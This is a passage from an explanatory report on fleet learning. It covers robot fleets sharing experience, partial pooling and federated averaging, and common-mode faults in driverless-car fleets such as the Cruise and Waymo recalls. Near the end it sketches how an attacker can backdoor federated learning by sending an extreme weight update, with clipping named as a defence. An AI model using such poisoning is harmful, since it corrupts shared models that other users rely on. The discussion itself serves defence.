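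With 16 robots, this search raised the phone-packing policy's success rate from 79.2 to 86.7 per cent. When the policy instead practised all the fleet's successes equally, most of which were things it already did well, the rate fell from the same starting point to 64.2 per cent.

### What happened as the fleet grew

Yu and colleagues tested every policy 120 times, 60 on each of the two robots that had supplied no training data. These are the success rates in per cent:

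| Task | Before fleet practice | 2 robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 98.3 | – | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | – | – | – |
| Folding T-shirts | 85.8 | – | 83.3 | 94.2 | 98.3 | – | – | – |
| Charging a phone | 60.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | – | – | – |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7 | – | – | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | – | – |
| Packing a phone | 79.2 | – | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

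The smallest fleet, with eight robots, ended practice with a lower success rate on all five tasks, including stool assembly and phone packing, although for flowers and T-shirts the difference was only two or three trials. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet collects too few successes to match all the ways the policy fails.

Learning from human corrections could fail even more badly. When a single robot collected the corrections, success at stool assembly fell from 63.3 per cent to 1.7 per cent, and at phone charging from 15.8 per cent to 0.8 per cent. This was probably because the policy adapted to one robot's workplace and one operator's habits, and was then tested elsewhere. With eight robots, the stool policy reached 80.0 per cent, but with 16 it dropped back to 63.3 per cent, perhaps because the operators could not watch so many robots closely.

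The phone-packing policy failed twice in 120 trials when trained with 96 robots and six times when trained with 64, a difference that could easily be luck. The drop from 16 failures with 16 robots to two with 96 is much too large to explain that way. But the policy was tested on only two robots, and all the training took place at a single site.

The fleet also beat methods that used far less experience, so those comparisons are little evidence of which method is better. RLT, which trains a small correction and leaves the large model unchanged, reached 85.0 per cent at phone packing with one robot and about 40 attempts, many of them with human help. Collective Experience Learning achieved almost the same result with 16 robots. Neither result is clearly better than the 79.2 per cent they both started from, but RLT avoided the drop in performance that occurred when a small fleet was used to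 retrain the whole model.

### More robots or more data?

Each robot practised for the same time regardless of fleet size, so 96 robots produced about six times as much experience as 16. The larger fleet also had more computing power and memory, because there was one training process for every four robots. Each process could hold up to 350,000 frames of recent successes, giving a total capacity of 1.4 million frames for 16 robots and 8.4 million for 96. The gain could come from having more examples, having more varied ones, or keeping them for longer.

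An operator deciding whether to connect its existing fleet can ignore this distinction, because more robots will bring more data anyway. It matters to anyone choosing between buying 80 more robots and running 16 for longer. To separate the causes, researchers would need four training runs:

| | 128 robot-hours in total | 768 robot-hours in total |
|---|---|---|
| 16 robots | 8 hours each | 48 hours each |
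| 96 robots | 80 minutes each | 8 hours each |

Comparing the two rows within a column would show the effect of using more robots with the same amount of experience, and comparing columns within a row would show the effect of more experience with the same robots. Yu and colleagues' runs correspond roughly to the top-left and bottom-right cells, which differ in both the number of robots and the amount of experience.

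The four runs would also need equal memory and an equal number of training updates for each hour of experience. Otherwise 96 robots would finish their 80 minutes before the policy had changed much, so they would get little practice with improved versions of it. Rotating robots between workstations would show whether any benefit of variety came from the robots or from their surroundings. Each run would need repeating, because two runs with the same settings can produce different results.

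Pan and colleagues' restocking experiment has the same problem, but they also recorded how long each fleet took to reach 80 per cent success, which allows a rough comparison:

| Robots | Success after 180 minutes | Minutes to reach 80% | Robot-minutes to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 | 174 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 | 253 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 | 287 |

Four robots reached the same point 2.4 times as fast as one, but used 65 per cent more robot time in total. If variety were a great advantage, they should have needed less robot time than the single robot. The result doesn't rule out a benefit from variety, because training on the central computer may have been the bottleneck. The four-robot policy had only 72 minutes of that training, while the single robot's policy had 174.

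Lin and colleagues' experiments with varied demonstrations, described earlier, are better evidence that variety helps, and the collapse of the stool policy after one robot's corrections is consistent with their results. Variety probably contributes to a fleet's gains, but none of these experiments measures how much.

### The people a fleet still needs

The 96-robot run lasted just under seven hours and produced 9,834 attempts. Operators had to judge each attempt and put the phone, box and accessories back, on average once every two and a half seconds across the fleet. When the operators went to lunch, all the robots stopped for an hour. At other times, about 65 of the robots were moving at any moment, and most of the rest were waiting for a reset or for an operator to label an attempt.

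The fleet also had 30 faults on 22 robots, including lost network connections, flat batteries and failed joints. The software restarted each robot separately, so the fleet lost only 1.3 per cent of its time to faults. A replay of the day's records showed that restarting the whole system for ten minutes after every fault would have lost about a quarter of the attempts. Making all the robots wait for the slowest before each update would have lost two-thirds.

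The methods therefore saved only some human work. People no longer had to take over a robot and demonstrate the right movement, which requires skill and constant attention. They still supplied the original demonstrations and corrections, and they had more labelling and resetting to do as the fleet grew. In *Learning While Deploying* and *SOP*, people also stood ready to take control.

Aircraft in service would need less resetting, since a landed aeroplane is ready for its next flight, and instruments could score much of the landing. But Collective Experience Learning needs failures to guide its search, and a fleet that failed in even 2 per cent of 9,834 attempts would have nearly 200 failures. An airline would have to collect failures in simulators or use lesser faults instead, such as long or bumpy landings.

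### How driverless-car fleets do it

Driverless cars already carry passengers, so their operators put more steps between experience and a new policy. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, described its procedure in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A model called the Critic searches records of driverless trips for poor driving. Waymo generates a better response to each case and adds it to the training data. It then tests the retrained driving model in simulation and releases it to the cars only after a safety review. The model in each car does not change between releases.

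Operators have to select from their logs because most driving is uneventful. Suppose one minute in 1,000 includes hard braking. If engineers keep every such minute and 1 per cent of the others, hard braking makes up 9 per cent of the training data, about 90 times its share on the road. This gives the model enough examples of emergencies to learn from, but it could lead the model to overpredict them and brake for no reason. Engineers can correct for this by giving the hard-braking minutes less weight in training, and can check for it by testing the model on unselected driving.

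Uneventful driving is also useful in large amounts. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo trained models of different sizes on up to 500,000 hours of driving. The models' errors fell as training compute increased, following a power law. Performance also improved in simulations where the model's own decisions affected what happened next. Making the best use of extra compute required increasing model size 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data. This limits what a growing fleet can gain from its logs alone, because the model has to fit on the car's computer and respond in a fraction of a second.

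The robot fleets updated much faster. In Learning While Deploying, a recording typically reached the central computer 41 seconds after the attempt ended, and a new policy reached the robots 38 seconds after its release. No safety review took place in between, and Wang and colleagues list as a limitation that their method does not explicitly address safety. When robots are handling shoes and teacups, a bad update can spoil a few attempts before the next one corrects it.

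## When is pooled learning better than individual learning?

Pooled learning is better when the differences between machines are smaller than the error each would make by learning alone. A machine with little data therefore benefits from pooling, but one with plenty of data may do worse with the fleet's shared model than with its own. Starting with the shared model and adjusting it with the machine's own data usually works better than either approach alone.

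### A fleet with one number to learn

Suppose each of the m aircraft in a fleet has to learn the rudder trim, in degrees, that keeps it flying straight. No two airframes are exactly alike, so the best trim varies slightly across the fleet, with variance t². Each flight gives an aircraft one reading of its own best trim, but gusts add a random error with variance s². Each aircraft has n readings.

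An aircraft that learns alone averages its own n readings, so its expected squared error is

alone = s²/n

If the operator averages the whole fleet's readings and gives every aircraft the result, the noise shrinks to s²/(mn). But the fleet's average trim is slightly wrong for any particular aircraft. The expected squared gap between one aircraft's best trim and the average of all m is t²(1 − 1/m), where the 1/m comes off because the aircraft is itself part of the average. So

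pooled = t²(1 − 1/m) + s²/(mn)

Pooling wins if this is less than s²/n. Subtracting s²/(mn) from both sides gives

t²(1 − 1/m) < (s²/n)(1 − 1/m)

and the bracket cancels for any fleet of two or more. Pooling therefore wins exactly when t² < s²/n, whatever the size of the fleet. Size affects only how much the operator wins or loses, because the gap between the two errors is (t² − s²/n)(1 − 1/m). A fleet of ten already gets 90 per cent of the gain or loss that an unlimited fleet would get.

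Say that s² = 1, t² = 0.04 and m = 100, so that a typical reading is off by 1 degree and a typical aircraft differs from the average by 0.2 degrees. The crossover comes at n = 1/0.04 = 25 readings. These are the expected squared errors:

| Readings per aircraft | Alone | Pooled | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.042 | 0.033 |
| 25 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.008 |

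More flying hardly helps the pooled estimate, since nearly all its remaining error comes from the differences between aircraft.

### Partial pooling

The last column uses a weighted compromise:

estimate = fleet average + w × (own average − fleet average)

w = t²/(t² + s²/n)

With five readings, w is 0.04/0.24, or one-sixth. If the fleet's average trim is 1.0 degree and an aircraft's own readings average 1.6 degrees, the estimate is 1.1 degrees. With 100 readings, w is 0.8 and the estimate is 1.48 degrees. The estimate therefore starts near the fleet average and moves toward the aircraft's own average as readings accumulate.

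The expected squared error is t² × (s²/n)/(t² + s²/n) if the operator knows the fleet average exactly. Estimating the average from these 100 aircraft raises the first figure in the column from 0.033 to 0.035 and barely changes the others. The operator also has to estimate s² and t². The variance of one aircraft's readings gives s², and the variance of the aircraft's averages gives t² + s²/n, so subtracting s²/n gives t². A fleet of three or four is too small to do this well.

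Partial pooling is best on average across the fleet, but it can give a worse estimate for an unusual aircraft. Suppose a repair has left one aircraft slightly bent, so that its best trim is 0.6 degrees from the fleet average. After five readings, the expected squared error of its trim estimate is 0.20 if it learns alone, about 0.26 with partial pooling and about 0.36 with full pooling. An airline would want to detect such an aircraft and let its estimate differ more from the fleet average.

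### Where real policies differ from the model

The model assumes that readings are independent, but twenty-five readings from one stormy week share the same weather and may be worth only a few independent ones. The model also assumes that the aircraft vary around a single average. If half the fleet has an older tail that needs +1 degree and the other half has a newer one that needs −1, the average of 0 suits neither, and the operator should pool data within each half. In real fleets, some machines also contribute far more data than others.

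A bigger difference is that full pooling in the model gives every aircraft the same trim. A pooled policy can behave differently on different machines, because its output depends on what each machine senses. The walking robots that inferred their load from recent movements could all have run identical weights. For such a policy, t² covers only the differences between machines that the policy cannot detect from its inputs. This may help explain why pooling worked for the 96 phone-packing robots, although they were also of the same type and did the same job at one site.

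The distance between two neural networks' weights is a poor guide to how differently the networks behave. Networks with very different weights can produce the same movements, and a small change to the weights can ruin a movement.

### A theorem with the same threshold

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, proved that a similar threshold applies to a much wider class of learning problems. They compared training alone with federated averaging, in which machines share weights instead of recordings. They measured the differences between machines by R², the average squared distance between each machine's best parameters and the fleet's average. If N is the total number of examples and constants are ignored, the errors are at most

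federated averaging: 1/N + R²

training alone: m/N

With equal shares of data, m/N equals 1/n, so the switch at R² = m/N matches the rule t² < s²/n, apart from constants. Chen and colleagues also showed that, on either side of the threshold, the better of the two simple methods is "minimax optimal", meaning that no other method can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor.

An operator can train both ways, test the results on data held back from training and keep the better one, without measuring R². Partial pooling can still be useful, because the theorem ignores constant factors such as two. In the trim example, partial pooling can at most halve the error of the better extreme. Chen and colleagues cautioned that these constants are crucial in practice and that more sophisticated methods may do better.

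The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks do not have such a loss, so the theorem guarantees nothing about a robot's policy. The lower limit on error also assumes that machines have roughly equal amounts of data. Even the practical advice has a gap for aviation, because an ordinary test on held-back flights will probably not reveal which policy is better if the two differ mainly in a wind that occurs once in 10,000 landings.

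Chen and colleagues also analysed FedProx, which gives each machine its own parameters but penalises them for straying from the shared ones. For the trim example, each aircraft would choose the value that minimises

½(trim − own average)² + (λ/2)(trim − shared value)²

Setting λ to 0 gives individual learning, and a very large λ gives full pooling. Setting λ to s²/(nt²) gives exactly the partial pooling above, so λ is 5 with five readings and 0.25 with 100. Chen and colleagues proved an error limit for FedProx that was looser than the theoretical best over part of the middle range, but they suspected that this was due to a weakness in their proof rather than in the method.

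### Averaging weights across sites

A team from University College London and Cisco tested federated averaging on large robot models. Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language-Action Models*, divided 40 simulated tasks among eight clients, each holding demonstrations of five. In each round, every client trained a copy of the model for 250 steps and a server averaged the results. They compared this with training one model on all the recordings together:

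| Model | Earlier training data | Success with pooled recordings | Success with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | over 10,000 hours | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | thousands of hours | 96.75% | 91.0% |
| SmolVLA | about 100 hours | 90.0% | 75.25% |

Duan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the earlier training. A well-trained model needs only small changes to learn new tasks, so the eight copies stay close together and their average still works. SmolVLA had to change much more, and its copies drifted apart. The explanation is plausible, but the three models also differ in size and design. The federated scores also come from the best round of each run, which slightly inflates them.

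When the researchers swapped the positions of objects, the averaged π0.5 model succeeded 43.25 per cent of the time, compared with 22.5 per cent for the model trained on pooled recordings. This may be because each client could memorise only its own five layouts, and averaging cancelled much of what the clients did not have in common.

Tests on real robots gave the opposite result. The researchers trained SO-101s, cheap open-source arms, to stack coloured cubes, using 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks. With two sites, π0.5 succeeded in 70.8 per cent of trials after training on pooled recordings and in 55.0 per cent with averaged weights. In a separate experiment with three sites, the figures were 67.8 and 43.3 per cent. The averaged policy usually reached for the right cube but failed to grip it firmly or place it precisely.

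The arms were all the same model, but the wrist positions recorded at two of the sites differed by 101.8 degrees on average and did not overlap. The difference came from how each site had calibrated its arm and how its operators worked. The pooled recordings contained the same difference, so it cannot alone explain the gap between pooled training and averaging separately trained networks. A network trained on all the recordings at once can perhaps learn from the camera images and joint readings which arm it is controlling. Separate training does not require networks to make this distinction, and averaging them does not add the ability.

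*FedVLA* (2025) reports better results on real robots, comparable to those of centralised training, using a method that gives more weight to clients whose networks resemble one another. It used a specially designed model, so the two studies do not directly conflict. Another practical obstacle, noted in *ForgeVLA* (2026), is that a robot's logs often contain images and movements but no record of the instruction it was following.

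### Sharing part of the network

A fleet can also share most of a network and let each machine keep some layers of its own. The shared part might interpret camera images while the local part turns that interpretation into movements for the machine's own arm. Duan and colleagues tested this in simulation with SmolVLA. Clients that shared the main network but kept their own action layers averaged 85.75 per cent success, each on its own five tasks, about ten points better than the fully shared model. Local layers made almost no difference to π0.5 and made GR00T worse.

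These scores do not show how much sharing contributed, because Duan and colleagues give no result for clients that trained alone. Without a client's own layers, the shared part succeeded in none of the trials, so a new robot joining the fleet would have no working policy until it had trained its own layers. RLT's small corrections avoid this problem because the frozen model beneath them already works.

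The researchers also tried using FedProx to train a single shared policy. With π0.5, it reached 94.25 per cent, compared with 97.5 per cent for plain averaging, because its penalty limited changes that the clients needed. Another alternative, FedAdam, reached 96.25 per cent. That is only five fewer successes than plain averaging in 400 trials, and the difference could be due to chance.

### Merging policies trained separately

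A tiny example shows why averaging fails when networks have trained from different starting weights. Suppose a network with two units is meant to output its input x:

output = max(0, x) − max(0, −x)

In one machine's network, the first unit has input and output weights of 1, and the second has input and output weights of −1. Another machine may learn the same function with the two units in the opposite order. Each network works on its own, but every weight in their average is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so the merged network always outputs 0.

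The remedy is to put the units into matching order before averaging. *Robot Fleet Learning via Policy Merging* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces Fleet-Merge, which does this for networks with memory. For each policy, it searches for the order of units that makes a blend of that policy and the fleet average best at imitating the demonstrations. It then averages the reordered policies and repeats the search. In simulation, the merged policy performed well on nearly all the 50 tasks that the original policies had learned between them.

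Federated averaging largely avoids the problem of mismatched units, because all copies of the network start from the same weights and each unit tends to keep the same function in every copy. Merging networks by reordering their units is more useful to organisations that have already trained policies independently. It still requires networks of the same design, and it cannot reconcile policies that produce different actions in the same situation.

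### When other robots' data hurt

Robots with different bodies provide a harder test of pooling. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes results from Open X-Embodiment, a dataset from 22 kinds of robot at 21 institutions. A model trained on the combined data beat the original method in four of five cases where a robot had little data of its own. Where a robot had plenty of data, the combined model did no better than the same kind of model trained only on that robot's data. We would expect this pattern from the trim example, although the datasets also differed in other ways.

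Data from another robot usually help less than the same amount of data from the robot that will do the job. In a table-clearing test in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), 400 demonstrations on one type of arm improved another type's performance, but not as much as demonstrations on the second arm did.

Pooling can also do serious damage. Abe, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets*, trained policies for 16 simulated walking robots, nine with four legs, six with two and one with six. When the data came from robots that already walked well, a shared policy did as well as separate ones. The researchers then took 70 per cent of the data from an early stage of training, when the robots were still walking badly. These are some of the rewards the policies earned:

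| Robot | Legs | Trained alone | Trained with the other 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 | 4 | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Badger | 4 | 16.0 | 40.5 |
| ANYmal B | 4 | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| Unitree H1 | 2 | 54.5 | 6.0 |
| Unitree G1 | 2 | 78.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of all 16 | | 39.4 | 37.6 |

Two robots that had been walking well failed almost completely, but the fleet's average fell by less than two points. An operator who looked only at the average could miss such a failure.

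Abe and colleagues blame conflicting gradients. A gradient is the change to the weights that would most improve the policy on a given set of data. If the change that helps a two-legged robot is roughly opposite to the one that helps the four-legged majority, the two cancel out or the majority's change outweighs the other. Poor data and more varied bodies both made such conflicts more common. Among robots whose reward changed by more than 10 points, those with more conflict tended to lose reward (a correlation of 0.815), but there were only six such robots. ANYmal B's gradients conflicted with the other robots' even more than H1's and G1's did, yet it lost almost nothing, so something else must also matter.

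The researchers then grouped the robots by how similar their bodies were, including the placement of joints and the strength of their controls, and updated the shared policy one group at a time. This raised the average reward from 37.6 to 52.0. Grouping at random gave only 38.7, and grouping by obvious features such as the number of legs gave 34.5. Part of the gain came from the extra updates that grouping involves. With the same number of updates, the ungrouped method reached 44.2, so grouping itself added about eight points.

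In a separate test, G1 learned faster when it started with a network trained on the other 15 robots and then continued on its own data. A robot can therefore benefit from a fleet's experience even if it should not run the fleet's policy. All of these results come from simulated walking.

Engineers can also choose which data to share. *X-Diffusion* (2025) trained robots on human demonstrations but used only as much of each as suited the way the robot moves. This improved performance on all five tasks, whereas earlier methods had often done worse than training on robot data alone. *Data Analogies Enable Efficient Cross-Embodiment Transfer* (2026) notes that researchers still do not know what a robot gains from another robot's data. It studies matched demonstrations, in which different robots do similar tasks in similar surroundings, so that a model can learn how their bodies correspond.

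### Copying in a changing world

The trim example also assumes that the best setting never changes. If the best setting changes, a fleet can get it wrong even when all its machines are identical. The anthropologist Rogers (1988) showed why in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, using an imaginary animal called the snerdwump.

The snerdwump's world is in one of two states, each with its own right behaviour. The right behaviour adds b to an animal's fitness, and the wrong one subtracts b. In each generation there is a probability u that the world reshuffles, after which both states are equally likely. Some animals explore, which always reveals the right behaviour but costs a fraction c of the benefit. The rest copy a random member of the previous generation, which in the simplest case costs nothing. If a share p of the animals copy, the average gains are

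explorer: b(1 − c)

copier: b(1 − p)(1 − u)/(1 − p(1 − u))

Suppose u = 0.1 and c = 0.5. An explorer always gains 0.5b. A copier gains 0.9b when nearly everyone else explores and 0.82b when half the animals copy. When 99 per cent copy, a copier gains only 0.08b, because most copiers are copying other copiers and the information is many generations old. Natural selection favours copying until copiers and explorers gain the same, which happens when 89 per cent copy. Everyone then gains 0.5b, the same as if copying had never evolved, a result biologists call Rogers's paradox.

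The paradox arises because each animal follows its own advantage, so a fleet operator can escape it. With these numbers, an operator who kept about 40 per cent of the machines exploring would get an average gain of about 0.67b. The operator could do better by having machines copy only from explorers. A copier would then gain 0.9b however many others copied. The fleet would still need some machines to explore, but a few test machines could be enough.

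Later researchers looked for conditions in which copying would benefit the animals too. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued in 1995 that it does if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate, for example by giving learners a good starting point. In 2007, Magnus Enquist and colleagues proposed "critical" learners, which copy first and explore only if the copied behaviour fails. In the example above, a population of critical learners would find the copied behaviour wrong only 5 per cent of the time, since half of all reshuffles leave the state as it was. Its average gain would be 1 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975 times b. This assumes that an animal can notice failure without losing anything, but an aircraft might have to land badly to discover that a copied landing technique no longer works.

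Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old?*, added animals of different ages to Rogers's model and found that the paradox remained. But if animals with the right behaviour live longer, the survivors are better models to copy. With this survival advantage, in a version where exploring succeeded only half the time, the population could become better adapted than a population of only individual learners.

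A fleet that trains only on its own policy's successes is like a population of copiers. It may keep repeating an approach that suited a runway before a new building changed the wind. Test aircraft, simulators with up-to-date conditions and human pilots could all be used to explore alternatives. However, *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (2025) considers the possibility that people who learn from AI systems become worse at learning about the world themselves. If pilots came to fly mainly as the automation does, their demonstrations would provide less new information.

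### Bandwidth, privacy and ownership

Wang and Zhang's team estimated that centralising a fleet's recordings could mean transferring terabytes a day, while sending weights would take megabytes. That comparison assumes small networks. The full π0.5 model takes up 7.24 gigabytes, about as much as four or five of the phone-packing recordings described earlier, and a client has to upload it every round, which comes to 724 gigabytes over 100 rounds. Duan and colleagues cut the upload to 0.24 gigabytes a round by training a small set of additional weights. This method matched full training for π0.5 after more rounds, but it lowered SmolVLA's success rate by 20 points.

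Keeping recordings on the aircraft only partly protects privacy, because someone with access to a trained model can sometimes reconstruct information about its training data. The December 2025 position paper *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation* lists this among the risks. It was published by two pilots' organizations, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA).

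The unions object mainly over who owns the data. Airlines already record flights for safety monitoring, which pilots accepted on the understanding that the data would stay confidential and be used only for that purpose. The unions say manufacturers must not aggregate pilots' data for commercial purposes. They want any use of the data in AI systems to require pilots' collective consent, and they want a legal agreement to pay pilots for the value their data create. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the ECA repeated these demands in comments on proposed European rules for AI in aviation.

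Pilots' unions have a financial interest in this argument, but the argument does not depend on it. If a manufacturer trained a landing policy on thousands of pilots' flights, it would be selling a skill that those pilots had spent years acquiring. Federated averaging would not answer the objection, because the weights would carry the skill out of the airline even if the recordings stayed behind. The unions also want the data to be used only within the scope of the system originally certified, which could prevent a manufacturer from using landings in one type of aircraft to train another.

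A4E, an association of European airlines, complains that dominant manufacturers restrict access to data from the aircraft that airlines operate, so airlines find the data difficult and sometimes impossible to retrieve and share. An airline might therefore be unable to pool its experience with other airlines even if its pilots agreed.

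## What happens when every machine in a fleet has the same fault?

All the machines can fail in the same way on the same day if conditions trigger the fault. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Machines that share a policy may fail no more often on average than machines that learned separately, but their failures come in clusters. One correction can also repair the whole fleet, once somebody has found the fault and its cause.

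### One failure a day, or a thousand at once

In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 machines, each machine has a 0.001 probability of failing on a given day, independently of the others. In a second fleet of the same size, all the machines share one fault, and the conditions that make them all fail have a 0.001 probability of arising on a given day. Both fleets average 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 failure a day.

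| | Independent faults | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day with none | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| Chance of a day with ten or more | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 31.6 |

All 1,000 machines in the second fleet fail on the same day once every 2.7 years on average. The fleet has a 37 per cent chance of getting through its first 1,000 days without a failure, so a clean record over that period is weak evidence that it is safe.

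Real fleets fall somewhere between the two, because most faults need a local trigger and only the machines that meet it fail. If the failures of any two machines have correlation ρ, the variance of the daily total is

np(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 machines, a correlation of only 0.01 makes the variance 11 times as large.

A city can tow away one stalled car a day, but 1,000 cars stalled at once could block its fire engines. California's 2026 rules for driverless cars therefore cover the fleet as a whole. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that officials can tell a company to direct its cars out of an emergency area within two minutes, and that the company must answer emergency services' calls within 30 seconds. Regulators also have reason to consider the whole fleet after a single crash because, unlike a human driver's crash,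 it is evidence about every car running the same policy.

### Cruise's 950 cars

In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi could not stop in time. It then dragged her 20 feet while trying to pull over, as described in TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident*.

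Cruise investigated the crash and told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that if a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of a car, its collision-detection software could make the car pull over when it should have stayed still. All 950 cars running the software had the defect. Cruise estimated that, without a fix, its cars might have had a similar crash that risked serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*.

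Later in October, California suspended Cruise's driverless cars with immediate effect, and the company stopped driverless operation across the country. By the time it filed the recall in November, it had updated its supervised test cars. But Cruise never resumed its driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding it in December 2024, so the fix was never tested in regular driverless use.

### Waymo and the school buses

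Waymo designs its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo described a side effect of the change in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). After a car stopped or slowed for a school bus with its red lights flashing, the software would calculate that the car was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on.

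Waymo deployed the software widely in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about an incident in Atlanta on the same date (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought there had very likely been other cases.

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and identified the behaviour. Between 5 and 17 November the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

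Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the fix. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the Austin school district had documented 23 violations by late January 2026, some of them after the December recall. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times).

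The fix may still have removed the fault it was written for. A second fault can produce the same behaviour, and a count of violations does not distinguish that from a failed fix. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes a case in Austin in January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

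### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car drove past a ramp-closure sign into a freeway construction zone in Phoenix, and five more such events followed on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. Seven of its cars then drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. These 13 events fell on only three days, as we would expect when many cars running the same policy reach the same closure.

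Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It updated all 3,871 affected cars between 16 and 29 June, but the improvement did not last. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which retells a later filing, lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. California then banned Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway driving nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

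### One correction for every machine

Sending out a correction usually takes less time than finding it. Waymo took 38 days from the first known school-bus event to decide on a fix, six more to begin releasing it and 12 to install it on every car. A fault in how its cars obeyed police hand signals contributed to a crash on 8 May 2026, and the update to correct it did not reach the whole fleet until 6 November.

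An operator can act faster by restricting where the machines go. On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car detected deep water on a 40 mph road and slowed but did not stop. Waymo changed the maps and weather limits for its 3,791 cars the same day, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The cars still had the fault, but they were less likely to encounter flooding.

An operator can correct a shared fault in every vehicle in the fleet, which no retraining of human drivers could match. Police can fine a driver who passes a stopped school bus, but the fine does not change how anyone else drives. Suppose a shared fault causes one failure a week and the operator needs eight weeks to correct it. The fleet has eight failures and then no more, while human drivers with the same failure rate go on having one a week.

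The comparison favours the fleet only if the shared fault cannot cause a catastrophe in a single day. A faulty car can often stop safely, but an aeroplane in the landing flare cannot. Regulators can ground the other aircraft, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after two crashes had killed 346 people. Flight-control software on every aircraft of that type could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor.

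### How an update breaks something that worked

The school-bus fault was a regression, in which an update damaged previously acceptable behaviour. Waymo's cars already had the feature for keeping out of the way. It relied on predictions of what other vehicles would do, and it went wrong when the prediction method changed. Engineers who tested only the predictions could have found an improvement.

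An update can raise a policy's average performance and still make it fail cases it used to handle. Suppose the old policy handles 9,500 of 10,000 test cases and the new one handles 9,600. The new policy may have fixed 300 cases and broken 200. Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, called such new failures "negative flips" and trained image classifiers to produce fewer of them. If most of the 200 are landings in gusts, an airline should reject the update. Engineers therefore need to compare the two versions case by case.

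### How bad data spread

Retraining can also spread one machine's fault to the others. Suppose cars normally brake hard in one minute of driving in 1,000, but one car in a fleet of 1,000 has a faulty sensor and brakes hard for no reason in one minute in ten. After each car has driven for 1,000 minutes, the 999 working cars have recorded 999 minutes with hard braking between them, and the faulty car has recorded 100. If the operator keeps all these minutes for training, the faulty car supplies about 9 per cent of them. Rare situations pose the same risk, because the few machines that encounter them supply all the examples.

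A policy can also contaminate its own training data if its errors are scored as successes. None of the cars that passed school buses had a collision, so if trips had been scored only on collisions, every one of those trips would have counted as a success.

In federated averaging, where machines share weights, an attacker can take over the average. Suppose 100 machines contribute equally, a certain weight is 0.3 on the honest ones, and an attacker wants it to be 0.5. The attacker sends 20.3, and the average becomes

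(99 × 0.3 + 20.3)/100 = 0.5

Bagdasaryan and colleagues described this attack in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020). The operator can limit how far any one machine may move the weights. With a limit of 0.05, an attacker can shift the average by only 0.0005, but the same limit applies to an uncompromised machine that has encountered a dangerous wind no other machine has. Whichever method it uses, the operator needs a record of which data trained which version. Otherwise it may restore a sound policy and then retrain the fault back into it.

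### Releasing to a few machines first

An operator can limit the damage by giving an update to a small share of the fleet and waiting. If a fault causes λ failures per hour, the chance of seeing at least one in H machine-hours is

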